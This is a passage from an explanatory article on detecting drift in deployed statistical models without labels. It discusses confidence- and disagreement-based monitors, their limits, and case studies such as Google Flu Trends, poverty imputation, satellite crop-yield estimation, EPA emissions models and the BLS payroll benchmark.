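The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases with confidence below the same t. Suppose a model gets 60 of 1,000 old cases wrong, and exactly 60 of its 1,000 predictions have confidence below 0.70, so t is 0.70. If 900 of 10,000 new cases fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 9%.

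Some of the 60 predictions below the threshold may be correct, and some of those above it may be wrong. The threshold makes these two groups equal in size on the old data, and the estimate stays correct as long as they remain equal on the new data.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text classifiers, using the labels of the new data only to check the estimates. They also tried a version that replaces the highest probability with a measure of how spread out all the probabilities are, and this version usually did best. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs and similar natural variations, 1.6 points on Amazon reviews, and 2.7 points on satellite images. On the satellite images, estimates based on average confidence were off by 12.8 points.

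The estimates were much worse when the new pictures showed subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar breeds within a known class of animal. In four tests of this kind, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, though ATC still beat the other methods. One of those methods uses earlier labelled shifts to learn how much accuracy drops when confidence drops, but the relationship it learned from blurred and re-collected pictures carried over poorly to new subtypes. On one of these datasets it was off by 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC.

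For comparison, an analyst labelling a random sample of cases would need roughly 80 to 220 labels to estimate accuracy with an average error of 2.7 points, depending on the accuracy itself. About five labels would give an average error of 18 points. ATC can therefore replace a fair amount of labelling in good conditions and almost none in bad ones, but an analyst cannot tell from the unlabelled data which conditions apply.

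Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple artificial problem with one reliable feature, which fully determines the outcome, and one that is merely correlated with it in the old data. If the classifier relies partly on the correlated feature, it loses accuracy as the correlation weakens, and ATC estimates the loss correctly. But if the reliable feature starts to vary over a narrower range, ATC overestimates accuracy.

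### Disagreement between models

Equally good models can disagree on unfamiliar cases, as the 15 versions of the kidney-injury model did. A rise in disagreement can therefore be a sign that new cases are of a kind the training data covered poorly. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a three-stage monitoring method called D3M.

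During training, developers build a neural network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution for each class's score instead of a single score. The main model's prediction uses the average of this distribution. Random draws from it provide many alternative predictions, so developers don't need to train more networks.

Calibration uses old cases that played no part in training, and it needs no labels. The program takes a random sample of m cases and draws K alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set k it calculates the share of cases on which the alternative prediction ŷ differs from the main prediction ȳ, and it keeps the largest share:

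φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}

Here 1{…} is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match. Many repetitions show how large φ normally gets when nothing has changed.

After deployment, the program calculates φ in the same way for m new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is above, say, the 90th percentile of the calibration values. This should produce a false alarm about 10% of the time when nothing has changed. The operator no longer needs the training data, which matters to a hospital that may not keep patient records next to the running model.

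Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new cases: heart patients at different hospitals, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 images, and microscope slides of lymph nodes prepared at different hospitals. They compared it with several other methods, including a version of MMD and Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and more training during use. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

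| New data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | MMD, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 27% |
| Re-collected pictures | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 5% |
| Lymph node slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 69% |

The best evidence for measuring disagreement comes from the re-collected pictures. They differ so subtly from the originals that MMD raised no more alarms than expected by chance, yet D3M detected the problem in about three-quarters of the trials with only 50 pictures. The results for heart patients are much less reliable. The detection rate fell when the sample grew from 10 to 20 patients, and at 50 patients its standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than its rivals on small samples.

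D3M is also more like the confidence methods than its description suggests. Its program draws each alternative prediction at random from the class probabilities, so disagreement is high mainly where the model is unsure. A confidently wrong model would produce little disagreement.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Methods that use no new labels calculate their statistics from the inputs alone. A model's prediction, its confidence and its disagreement with another fixed model are all functions of the input x. If p(x) stays the same, the distribution of any such function T(x) also stays the same, even if p(y|x) changes. These methods therefore can't detect a change in p(y|x) alone, whatever the statistic or sample size.

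Solozobov checked the point on the Lending Club data by flipping the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans in a year. All four monitors gave exactly the same values as before. None of them uses the outcome, so the result confirms only that the software worked as intended. Another test, closer to real conditions, added the same noise to the inputs twice, once with the original outcomes and once with up to 20% of them flipped. Again, each monitor gave the same readings both times. Similarly, an input monitor may well raise an alarm in a recession, but the size of its reading doesn't depend on how much repayment has changed.

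Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models could expose an attack on a fraud model even if the input distribution appears unchanged. If the models are fixed, this can work only if the inputs have changed in a way that simpler tests missed, for example through unusual combinations of familiar values.

Garg and colleagues worked out what an analyst would have to assume to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data without new labels. Suppose the analyst knows the old distribution p_old(x, y) and the new distribution of inputs p_new(x) perfectly. According to Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1, this knowledge and the assumptions together determine the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new data if and only if they determine p_new(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Estimating accuracy in general therefore takes as much knowledge as finding the best possible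 predictor for the new data.

If only one relationship is possible, an analyst can calculate the error rate from it. If more than one is possible, no method can give the right error rate for every classifier. Suppose two relationships, A and B, both fit everything the analyst knows. Take a classifier that predicts "no" where the outcome is more likely under A than under B, and "yes" where it is less likely. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the unlabelled data look the same either way, so no method can give the right error rate in both cases. A particular classifier might happen to be equally accurate under A and B, but nobody could know this without knowing more about A and B.

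Some assumptions do narrow the possibilities to one. Under covariate shift p(y|x) has not changed, so the analyst can reuse old labelled cases and give more weight to those that have become more common:

new error = average over old cases of [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × 1{f(x) ≠ y}

This requires that every kind of new case also occurred among the old ones. Under label shift, the same formula holds with weight p_new(y) / p_old(y), and the analyst can usually estimate the new outcome frequencies from the mix of inputs.

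Unlabelled data cannot always show which assumption is right. Garg and colleagues construct an example with one measurement, which follows a bell curve centred on one value in cases without the outcome and on another value in cases with it. In the old data, a share α of cases belongs to the first curve. The new measurements fit the same two curves, but with a share β. This could be label shift, in which the outcome has become more or less common, or covariate shift, in which the mix of measurements has changed but the chance of the outcome at each value has not. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, but they generally imply different error rates.

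In the two-valued example, suppose the share of cases with x = 1 rises from 20% to 37.4%. Accuracy is then 93.1% under covariate shift and 90.6% under label shift. The gap is only 2.5 points because both assumptions limit how the distribution can change. If p(y|x) could change in any way, the same inputs would be consistent with any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Garg and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that the two error rates in their example differ for every classifier. Their derivation contains a sign error, and the two rates are equal if half the old cases have the outcome and the classifier divides the cases midway between the two curves. This exception doesn't make a general method possible, because an analyst who doesn't know which kind of shift has occurred would still get the wrong answer for most classifiers.

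Outside knowledge can sometimes determine which kind of shift has occurred. Doctors who know that an epidemic is under way may have good reason to assume label shift, but this is a medical judgement that they could not have made from the unlabelled records alone.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

Inputs can also change a great deal without any loss of accuracy. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) gives an exact example. Suppose x and y have fixed standard deviations σ_x and σ_y and correlation ρ, and y is scattered evenly around a straight line in x. If the mean of x rises by d and the mean of y rises by ρ(σ_y/σ_x)d, the line and the scatter around it stay the same. A model that had learned the line would make errors of the same size as before, however large d was. Given enough cases, a KS test on x would still raise an alarm for any d.

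Real monitors also raise alarms about differences that don't matter, partly because of how significance tests work. With 100,000 cases in each group, a gap of less than one percentage point is enough to trigger an alarm. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. Staff who receive such alarms every week will soon stop investigating them.

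D3M tries to avoid this by raising an alarm only when plausible models disagree more than usual. If the inputs shift to a region where the training data left little doubt about the right prediction, disagreement stays low and D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on hospital records with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while several of the other methods raised many more. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to groups with a growing share of older patients. Performance dropped clearly and all the methods detected the drop, so D3M's advantage on these records was in raising fewer false alarms.

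Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M with two possible outcomes. They assume that the correct label for any given input is the same before and after deployment, which rules out concept drift. They show that if the true labelling rule is among the plausible models, then whenever accuracy falls, at least one plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old.

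Ruling out false alarms also requires the reverse, that more disagreement implies lost accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues say that it does if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the old data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs (the largest difference in probability that any event can have under the two distributions). But disagreement between two fixed models is such an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ. This is less than 2(κ + ε) for any real shift, so no real shift can meet the condition. Their bound on false alarms still holds for shifts in which no plausible model disagrees more than before, but some harmless shifts do not fit that description. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes mainly from the hospital experiment.

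The theory also implies that D3M cannot reliably detect some drift even when the labelling rule is unchanged. If plausible models can already disagree as much on old cases as on new ones, D3M raises hardly more alarms than it would by chance, however many new cases it receives. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model to begin with, because this leaves less room for disagreement on the old data.

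### Recent benchmarks

Drift that changes the inputs is detectable in principle, but a given detector may still miss it. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, introduced one artificial change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. A detector scored well if it raised an alarm soon after the change and raised few false alarms.

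Two of the detectors used no labels. ABCD(X) checks for changes in the inputs, and STUDD trains a second model to copy the original and checks for a rise in copying errors. The table compares their average ranks for sudden changes (1 is best) with SEED's, which tracks the model's actual errors and was among the best detectors overall.

| Change | ABCD(X), no labels | STUDD, no labels | SEED, with labels |
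|---|---|---|---|
| Input columns change places | 1.0 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Cases with high values of one input disappear | 12.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| One outcome becomes rarer | 13.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| One outcome gets the label of another | 13.1 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The last row shows concept drift with unchanged inputs, so the two label-free detectors were bound to do poorly. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that these detectors do better when the inputs change. For ABCD(X), this is true only when columns swap places, a gross fault that resembles a scrambled data feed. It ranked close to last when all cases above the median of one input disappeared, although this removes half the range of that input. It did no better when one outcome became rarer, which normally also changes the mix of inputs.

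The benchmark favors detectors that use labels, because each label arrived immediately after the prediction. Ranks also do not show how large the differences were. The results therefore do not establish whether a lender that waits two years for labels would do better with SEED or STUDD. Two label-free detectors did perform very differently on the same change in the benchmark, so an operator choosing one needs some idea of what kind of drift to expect.

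In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) looked for a model's blind spots before deployment. They fitted a causal model to a survey on mental health in the technology industry, with equations that describe how some answers influence others. They then weakened or strengthened one of these influences in small steps, generated artificial respondents at each step, and scored the classifier against outcomes that the simulation also supplied. This gave them a breaking point, the smallest change that pushes performance below a chosen limit. They found weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not reveal. Such a simulation cannot detect drift after launch, and it covers only the changes its designers chose to test. But it can show an operator that a certain change would harm performance without triggering the usual monitors.

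### Early warning from missing and late inputs

The best evidence for label-free monitoring comes from faults in the data supply. In the four clinical systems that Kopanitsa studied, the hospital could count missing and late inputs at each prediction. The labels took one to three days for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for the imaging system and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. Missing and late inputs increased before calibration got worse or at the same time. Kopanitsa also compared these counts with calibration one and two time intervals later, and the order held when he removed any one system from the analysis.

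This kind of monitor requires little new data collection, because most hospitals already record when data arrive. It also often shows staff what to repair, which a high PSI for patients' ages does not. A missing laboratory result is a fault in itself, so staff can restore the feed without waiting to learn whether any patient got worse.

The study did not test an alarm with a fixed threshold, so it cannot show how many warnings would have been false or how many weeks earlier a hospital would have been warned. The link between missing inputs and poor calibration was also strongest where early warning was least useful, in the intensive care and sepsis systems, whose labels arrived within two weeks (standardised coefficients of −0.42 and −0.38). It was weaker in the outpatient (−0.24) and imaging (−0.21) systems, where changes in the set of available inputs were a better guide.

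Counts of missing and late data also don't detect changes in medical practice. If doctors had started treating suspected sepsis earlier while measurements kept arriving on time with their usual values, the model's predicted risks could have become much too high without any change in these counts.

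## When a model replaces the measurement that could expose its errors

A hospital with a sepsis model learns within about two weeks which patients had sepsis, because doctors have to diagnose them anyway. Other outcomes are recorded only if somebody pays to measure them. To find out whether a family is poor, an interviewer may spend an hour or two asking what it ate and bought. An organisation that uses a model to avoid this expense also gives up the labels that could show when the model has gone wrong.

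A model can replace a measurement in stages. An agency trains a model on a costly measurement, at first to fill gaps or to get figures sooner. For some time it has both predictions and measurements, and they agree. The measurement starts to look redundant, so the agency drops it or makes it less often. Officials use the predictions as data, for example to pay insurance claims or to compare one year with the next. When the relationship between the inputs and the outcome later changes, the predictions become wrong, but the agency has few or no measurements to check them against.

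Agreement between the model and the measurements shows only that the relationship held while the agency was still measuring. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the measurements are unnecessary, although each of these decisions can look sensible at the time.

### Why the output still looks plausible

Suppose a statistical office uses the model from the earlier two-valued example and publishes the average of its probabilities as an estimate of how common the outcome is:

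0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

In that example, concept drift cut the outcome rate for x = 1 to 50%. The true overall rate is now 14%, but the office publishes 22% again, and the figure looks reliable because it hasn't changed.

The estimate can even move in the right direction. If the share of cases with x = 1 later rises from 20% to 25%, the published rate goes up by 4.3 percentage points and the true rate by 2.3. Someone who knew from other evidence that the outcome was becoming more common would take the published increase as confirmation that the estimate was accurate.

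Predictions also tend to look tidier than measurements. The variance of an outcome has two parts:

Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) + E[Var(y|x)]

A model's inputs account for some of the variation in an outcome, and the rest is variation among cases with the same inputs. A good model's predictions contain only the first kind of variation, so a map of predicted poverty is smoother than a map of poverty measured in a small survey. Readers can easily mistake this smoothness for precision.

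Retraining doesn't help if staff have stored the predictions in the database field that used to hold measurements. A new model trained on that field would learn to copy the old one and would score almost perfectly on held-out cases. Monitoring the inputs can't replace the measurements either, because unlabelled data can't show whether p(y|x) has changed.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends' errors came to light because it never replaced official flu surveillance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes estimates of the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, typically about two weeks late. Google could count searches immediately, so its engineers built a model that used those counts to estimate the CDC's figure before the CDC published it.

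*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some were likely to match by chance. If an unrelated term had a one-in-a-million chance of matching well enough, about 50 such terms would get through, and the model used only 45. The engineers noticed that searches about high school basketball followed the flu season closely, and they removed such terms by hand. The paper calls the resulting model "part flu detector, part winter detector". In 2009 the model completely missed the swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual flu season, and Google revised the model.

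From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure.

A common explanation for the errors was alarming news coverage, which can lead healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but the errors had lasted for more than two years, and the revised model's estimates had remained accurate during earlier flu scares. They suspect Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, which could lead someone who had typed in "flu" to look for treatments. In February 2012 it reported showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough, which could prompt them to look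 up how to tell flu from a cold. Both kinds of search correlated closely with the model's errors.

That is only a correlation, and Lazer and colleagues had to find it with a public Google tool because the company had never published its 45 search terms. If they are right, the cause was concept drift, because a given volume of searches now indicated less flu than before. Without CDC reports, even Google's engineers could not have measured the distortion.

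Google's model had an average error of 0.49 percentage points of doctor visits, while a simple projection from past CDC reports and the usual seasonal pattern had an average error of 0.31. Even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates of current flu than the model did.

The same CDC reports could have corrected the model. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with older CDC data, the seasonal pattern and the model's own recent errors, the average error fell to 0.23 points. That was about a quarter lower than the error of a projection from CDC data alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Much of the model's error was correctable because one week's error was a good predictor of the next week's. But this correction required a steady supply of CDC reports, since nobody could calculate the recent errors without them.

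If the CDC had ended its surveillance in 2010, Google's chart would still have risen every winter and fallen every spring. Its readers would have concluded that the country had just had two severe flu seasons in a row.

### Poverty estimates in a crisis

Low-income countries conduct full surveys of household consumption only once every seven years on average. To estimate poverty between them, researchers use survey-to-survey imputation. They train a model on the latest full survey, then apply it to a new survey of 10 to 20 mostly yes-or-no questions, which interviewers can ask by phone. *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) examines how accurate these estimates are when a crisis occurs between the two surveys.

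The researchers used pairs of full surveys from Afghanistan, Uganda and Rwanda. In each country, they trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, on the earlier survey and applied them to the later one, which had also measured consumption. The table gives results from their summary, the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*.

| Country | Measured poverty, earlier survey | Measured poverty, later survey | Models with slow-moving inputs | Linear model with fast-changing inputs added |
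|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34–43% | 53.3% |
| Uganda, before and after the 2019/20 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |

The standard inputs, such as housing, possessions and education, barely change in a crisis. The estimated poverty rate is an average of the model's predictions over all households, so it barely changes either. This is true of any model that relies on these inputs, and more flexible models did no better. In a simulated severe shock, a model without fast-changing inputs estimated a poverty rate of 46% when the true rate was 84%.

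As with flu, an old measurement was sometimes more accurate than a new prediction. An official who assumed that Afghan poverty was still 38.3% would have been wrong by 16.2 percentage points. The models' errors ranged from about 11.5 to 20.5 points, so at least one model did worse. In Uganda, every model that predicted a fall was less accurate than the old figure.

In Rwanda, by contrast, all four models performed well without any fast-changing inputs. The economy grew between the surveys of 2005/06 and 2010/11, and housing and possessions improved along with consumption. This suggests that an agency could come to trust a model too much if it compared predictions with measurements during years of growth. It would find good agreement but learn little about how the model would perform in a recession.

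Yoshida and colleagues recommend asking about things that change within days or weeks of a shock, such as whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week, or how it rates its own economic situation. With these questions added, the linear model's error was only 1.2 points in Afghanistan and 0.7 in Uganda. These results are good evidence for improving the inputs before trying a more complicated algorithm. An Afghan agency that asked these questions in a short survey could have detected nearly all of the rise without measuring consumption again.

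The remedy depends on a stable link between the new inputs and welfare. If an aid agency hands out sugar during a famine, poor families will report eating it and the model will underestimate poverty. If a cattle disease empties the meat markets, families that can afford meat will go without it and the model will overestimate poverty. The researchers warn against using goods that people buy less of as they get richer. *Stress Testing Survey to Survey Imputation*, by Corral Rodas, Ham and colleagues, examines when such predictions fail. Yoshida and colleagues cite its finding that estimates can be severely biased when this link changes.

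A poverty rate requires more stability than an average does. Suppose that among households with the same answers x, the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve with mean m(x) and standard deviation σ. If z is the logarithm of the poverty line, the share of these households that are poor is

P(poor | x) = Φ((z − m(x)) / σ)

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. If the mean is one standard deviation above the line, 16% are poor. Now suppose a crisis makes these households more unequal, so that σ rises by a quarter while the mean stays the same. The share of poor households rises to 21%. A model that predicted average log consumption perfectly would miss this increase if it still used the old σ. Yoshida and colleagues accordingly require the whole distribution of welfare, given the inputs, to stay the same.

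They advise agencies to compare their estimates with economic growth, food security and other indicators of poverty. This comparison could have exposed the error in a predicted fall in poverty during a lockdown, but it is too imprecise to tell whether the true rate is 53% or 45%. Only a second full survey could show that the estimates with fast-changing inputs were nearly right in Afghanistan and Uganda. The researchers plan to extend their evidence to more than 50 countries and 100 episodes, and will need measured consumption for those too.

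### Crop insurance without crop cutting

India's national crop insurance scheme now uses model predictions to determine payments to farmers for their losses. Officials have traditionally estimated these losses by crop cutting. They choose fields at random, harvest a small plot in each, and record the yield. In 2023 the agriculture ministry introduced the Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH), a set of approved models that estimate yields mainly from satellite images and weather data.

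According to a government answer to the Parliament of India, the model's estimate must have a weight of 30% in the official yield for paddy and wheat, alongside crop cutting. The state of Madhya Pradesh gave the model a weight of 100% for selected crops, including soybean, wheat and paddy, from the monsoon season of 2023, as Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* reports. Soybean growers in particular have since complained of late and inadequate payments. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Implementation of Yield Estimation System Based on Technology YES-TECH in Madhya Pradesh* (2026) calls Madhya Pradesh the first state to rely fully on the technology for claims, and mentions local calls to abandon the technology.

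The complaints don't prove that the model is wrong, because farmers may be unhappy with a low payment even if it is correct. But the two rules leave officials with different evidence for settling the dispute. Suppose the model estimates a yield of 1,000 kilograms per hectare and crop cutting gives 700. With weights of 30% and 70%, the official yield is 790, and anyone can compare the two figures and see the difference of 300. With a weight of 100% for the model, the official yield is 1,000. If a farmer then says that the true yield was 700, neither the farmer nor the state has a measurement to check that against, unless somebody has cut plots in the same area anyway.

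However, the Centre for Science and Environment describes the old method, crop cutting, as slow, expensive and highly susceptible to error and manipulation. A satellite model may well be more accurate than a yield recorded by an official who weighed the crop carelessly or never visited the plot, and a manipulated yield would be a poor check on any model. The state could find out which method is better by paying for a small number of carefully supervised crop cuts. In May 2026, the state's cabinet extended the insurance scheme for another five years, according to New Kerala's *MP Cabinet Approves Rs 11,608 Crore Crop Insurance Scheme for 5 Years* (2026), and the state continues to use satellite and weather data to assess yields.

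### The argument from cost and speed

A government deciding where to send food aid this month can't wait several years for the next consumption survey, so its realistic alternative to the model is an old figure or a guess. In the cases above, the old figure is sometimes more accurate than the model, but a model with good inputs can be far more accurate than the old figure.

Measurement also costs money that could be spent elsewhere. In 2015 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that adding 85,000 employer accounts to its payroll survey would cost $16 million a year. If a model is accurate enough for the decision it informs, more measurement may be wasteful. How often to measure depends on how quickly the model might drift and how much harm an undetected error would do.

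Canada's crop estimates show that a model can safely replace part of a measurement programme. Statistics Canada (2021) has used satellite data to model its September crop yields since 2016, and in 2020 it replaced its July yield estimates with modelled ones as well. It kept a November survey of farmers for the final figures. In 2021, when severe drought cut production by 35%, the model's September estimate of the canola harvest was 12.782 million tonnes. The farmers' survey put the harvest at 12.595 million, according to AGCanada's *Canola declines, durum drops in new StatsCan estimates*, so the model was only 1.5% too high.

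The satellite model probably still worked because drought changes its main input, the appearance of fields, within weeks, whereas a fall in income does not change the appearance of a house. The model was less reliable earlier in the season. Its August estimate of 14.75 million tonnes, reported in Alberta Farmer Express' *Prairie crops downgraded in latest StatsCan estimates* (2021), was 17% above the final figure, although some of the damage may have happened after that estimate. The model also relied on historical averages for the area harvested, and Statistics Canada warned that farmers might abandon more fields than usual. The agency could publish an uncertain estimate in August because the survey would correct it in December.

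### Emissions models with compulsory measurements

Regulators can make such checks a condition of using the model. Many industrial plants have to show that their emissions stay within legal limits, usually with an instrument that continuously measures pollutants in the chimney. A predictive emissions monitoring system, which can be cheaper, instead calculates emissions from operating data such as fuel flow and temperature. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) sets out what a plant must do to use such a model.

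EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017) gives the procedure. Before the model goes into use, the operator compares its predictions with direct measurements at low, medium and high load. This takes at least nine test runs, or 27 if the plant has to show continual compliance with a limit. The relative accuracy is

RA = (|d̄| + |cc|) / R̄, with cc = t × S_d / √n

where d̄ is the average difference between prediction and measurement, S_d is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of runs and R̄ is the average measurement. The factor t comes from a statistical table and is 2.306 for nine runs. Despite its name, relative accuracy is a measure of error, so lower is better. It must not exceed 10% for concentrations above 100 parts per million (ppm). The limit is 20% between 10 and 100 ppm, and below 10 ppm the average difference must not exceed 2 ppm.

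Suppose nine runs at one load give an average measurement of 200 ppm, an average difference of 8 ppm and a standard deviation of 9 ppm. Then cc is 6.9 and the relative accuracy is 7.5%, so the model passes. If the average difference grows to 14 ppm, the relative accuracy becomes 10.5% and the model fails. A model whose errors are large but cancel out on average can also fail, because cc rises with the scatter of the differences.

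After certification, the operator must check the sensors every day. Each input also has an approved range, and predictions made from inputs outside their ranges don't count as evidence of compliance. These forms of label-free monitoring deal with faulty inputs and unfamiliar conditions. They can't reveal that an ageing turbine now emits more pollution at the same sensor readings, so the operator must also measure emissions directly every quarter. In three of the year's four quarters, this is an audit of at least three half-hour measurements, and in the other it is a longer test of at least nine runs. If the model fails, or if the plant changes in a way that could significantly affect its emissions, the operator must recertify the model.

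At the minimum, these audits add up to less than eight hours of measurement a year. If a plant's model passes all of them in the first year and the yearly test in the second, the plant may replace the three quarterly audits with one in the middle of the year. After a single failure, it must return to quarterly audits. Sudden drift may therefore take longer to find at a plant with a good record, but the measurements never stop altogether.

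EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2016) confirms that a quarterly audit need not cover several load levels, so a model that had drifted only at low load could pass an audit at high load. The 10% accuracy limit is demanding, however. Several commenters objected that it was twice as strict as the 20% limit for continuous monitors used for the same purpose. EPA replied that the 20% limit reflected 1970s instruments, and that test data showed most installed models could repeatedly meet the 10% limit.

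### The US payroll survey and its yearly benchmark

Every month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks more than 600,000 workplaces how many people they employ. According to the bureau's *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), the survey can't include new businesses until they are at least a year old, because they first have to appear in tax records and then agree to take part. Businesses that close are also hard to identify, because they stop replying, and so do many healthy ones.

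*Measuring Payroll Employment* (Decker, 2026) explains how the agency fills the gap in two steps. The agency first assumes that businesses that don't reply have grown at the same rate as similar ones that do. This is false for businesses that have closed, but the jobs wrongly credited to them stand in for jobs at new businesses, which the survey misses. New businesses usually create more jobs than this accounts for, so the agency then adds a forecast of the difference from a time-series model called the birth–death model, which is fitted to about five years of past tax records.

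In the 12 months to March 2025, the forecast made up more than 70% of the private-sector job gains that the agency published each month. The model's inputs are several months old. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that a sharp change in trend can therefore cause large errors.

As a safeguard, the agency benchmarks its estimates once a year, replacing the one for March with a count based mainly on unemployment insurance tax records. Nearly all employers must file these records, which cover about 97% of the jobs in question, so the agency gets a nearly complete set of labels without running another survey.

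The March 2025 count was 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, below the estimate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The average absolute revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. For March 2026, the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) gives a much smaller preliminary revision of −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%. The final figure is due in February 2027.

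The birth–death model caused only part of these errors. For March 2024, the revision was −598,000 jobs overall and −635,000 in the private sector. The agency compared its birth–death forecasts with what the tax records later showed and found the forecasts 256,000 jobs too high, about 40% of the private-sector revision. For March 2025, Decker puts the model's share at only 14%. The model's share averaged 34% in the large revisions of 2022, 2024 and 2025, compared with 82% in those of 2009, 2010 and 2012.

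Decker's shares make the model look somewhat better than it was in real time, because they use forecasts that the agency had already updated at the previous benchmark. In early 2025 the agency also changed how it made those updates, which cut the error in the following revision by more than 200,000 jobs. Without that change, the model's share for March 2025 would have been roughly 30%, still well under half.

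Most of the 2025 error therefore came from the survey. In September 2025, before the birth–death error was known, the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified two other sources of error. Businesses had reported fewer employees in their tax records than in the survey, and businesses that hadn't answered the survey had reported fewer employees in those records than businesses that had. Someone who saw only the total revision might have blamed the model and spent money improving it, even though survey responses and nonresponse caused more of the error.

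The benchmark has also led to better forecasts. Before 2011, some forecasts reached 21 months beyond the latest tax records. After large errors during the recession of 2008–09, the agency began to update the model every quarter. Since February 2026, it has also routinely used the current month's growth among surveyed businesses in its forecasts. Decker notes that this may exaggerate random fluctuations in the survey, and later benchmarks will help show whether it does.

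Without the benchmark, errors would accumulate, because the agency calculates each month's employment by adding an estimated change to the previous month's level. The revisions for March 2023, 2024 and 2025 were −187,000, −598,000 and −861,000, the last excluding a small reclassification. If the agency had stopped benchmarking after March 2022 and its monthly estimates had otherwise been the same, its figure for March 2025 would have been too high by about 1.6 million jobs, or about 1% of all employment. A chart of the monthly figures would have shown nothing unusual.

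The tax records also contain errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a revision as the difference between two independently derived counts, each with its own errors. The final correction also comes late. The agency didn't revise its estimate for April 2024 to match the March 2025 count until February 2026, although earlier tax data had given some warning.

A yearly count of jobs also can't show when during the year the error arose. The agency assumes that the error built up evenly since the previous March, so it subtracts a twelfth of the total from the first month, two twelfths from the second, and so on. For the 2024 benchmark, this lowered the estimate for September 2023 by about 299,000 jobs, half of the full revision. If the whole error had arisen during a brief slump that autumn, the revised series would still spread it over twelve months, and the slump would not appear.

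## What makes ground truth independent of the model

The tax records used to correct the US payroll figures are a good check because employers file them regardless of what the birth–death model forecasts. Many other labels depend on the model they are supposed to check. A bank learns about repayment only from people its model approved, and a hospital's sepsis alarm affects treatment and therefore which patients get worse. Such labels can hide drift even when they are accurate, recent and plentiful.

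Ground truth is independent of a model under three conditions:

- The model has no part in the label's value, which means that it neither supplies the label nor changes the outcome.
- Whoever assigns the label has not seen the model's prediction.
- The choice of cases to label does not depend on the prediction.

Ground truth is independent of a model when the model doesn't affect which cases are checked, how they are labeled, or the outcomes themselves. For example, a pathologist who examines a biopsy from every fiftieth patient without knowing the model's scores provides independent ground truth, provided that the scores haven't already led doctors to treat the disease.

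### Labels only for approved cases

A judge finds out whether a defendant will return to court only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this example to describe labels that exist only because of earlier decisions, and points out that the labelled cases are not a random sample. Credit scores have the same problem, because a lender observes default only if it approved the applicant and the applicant accepted the loan (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022).

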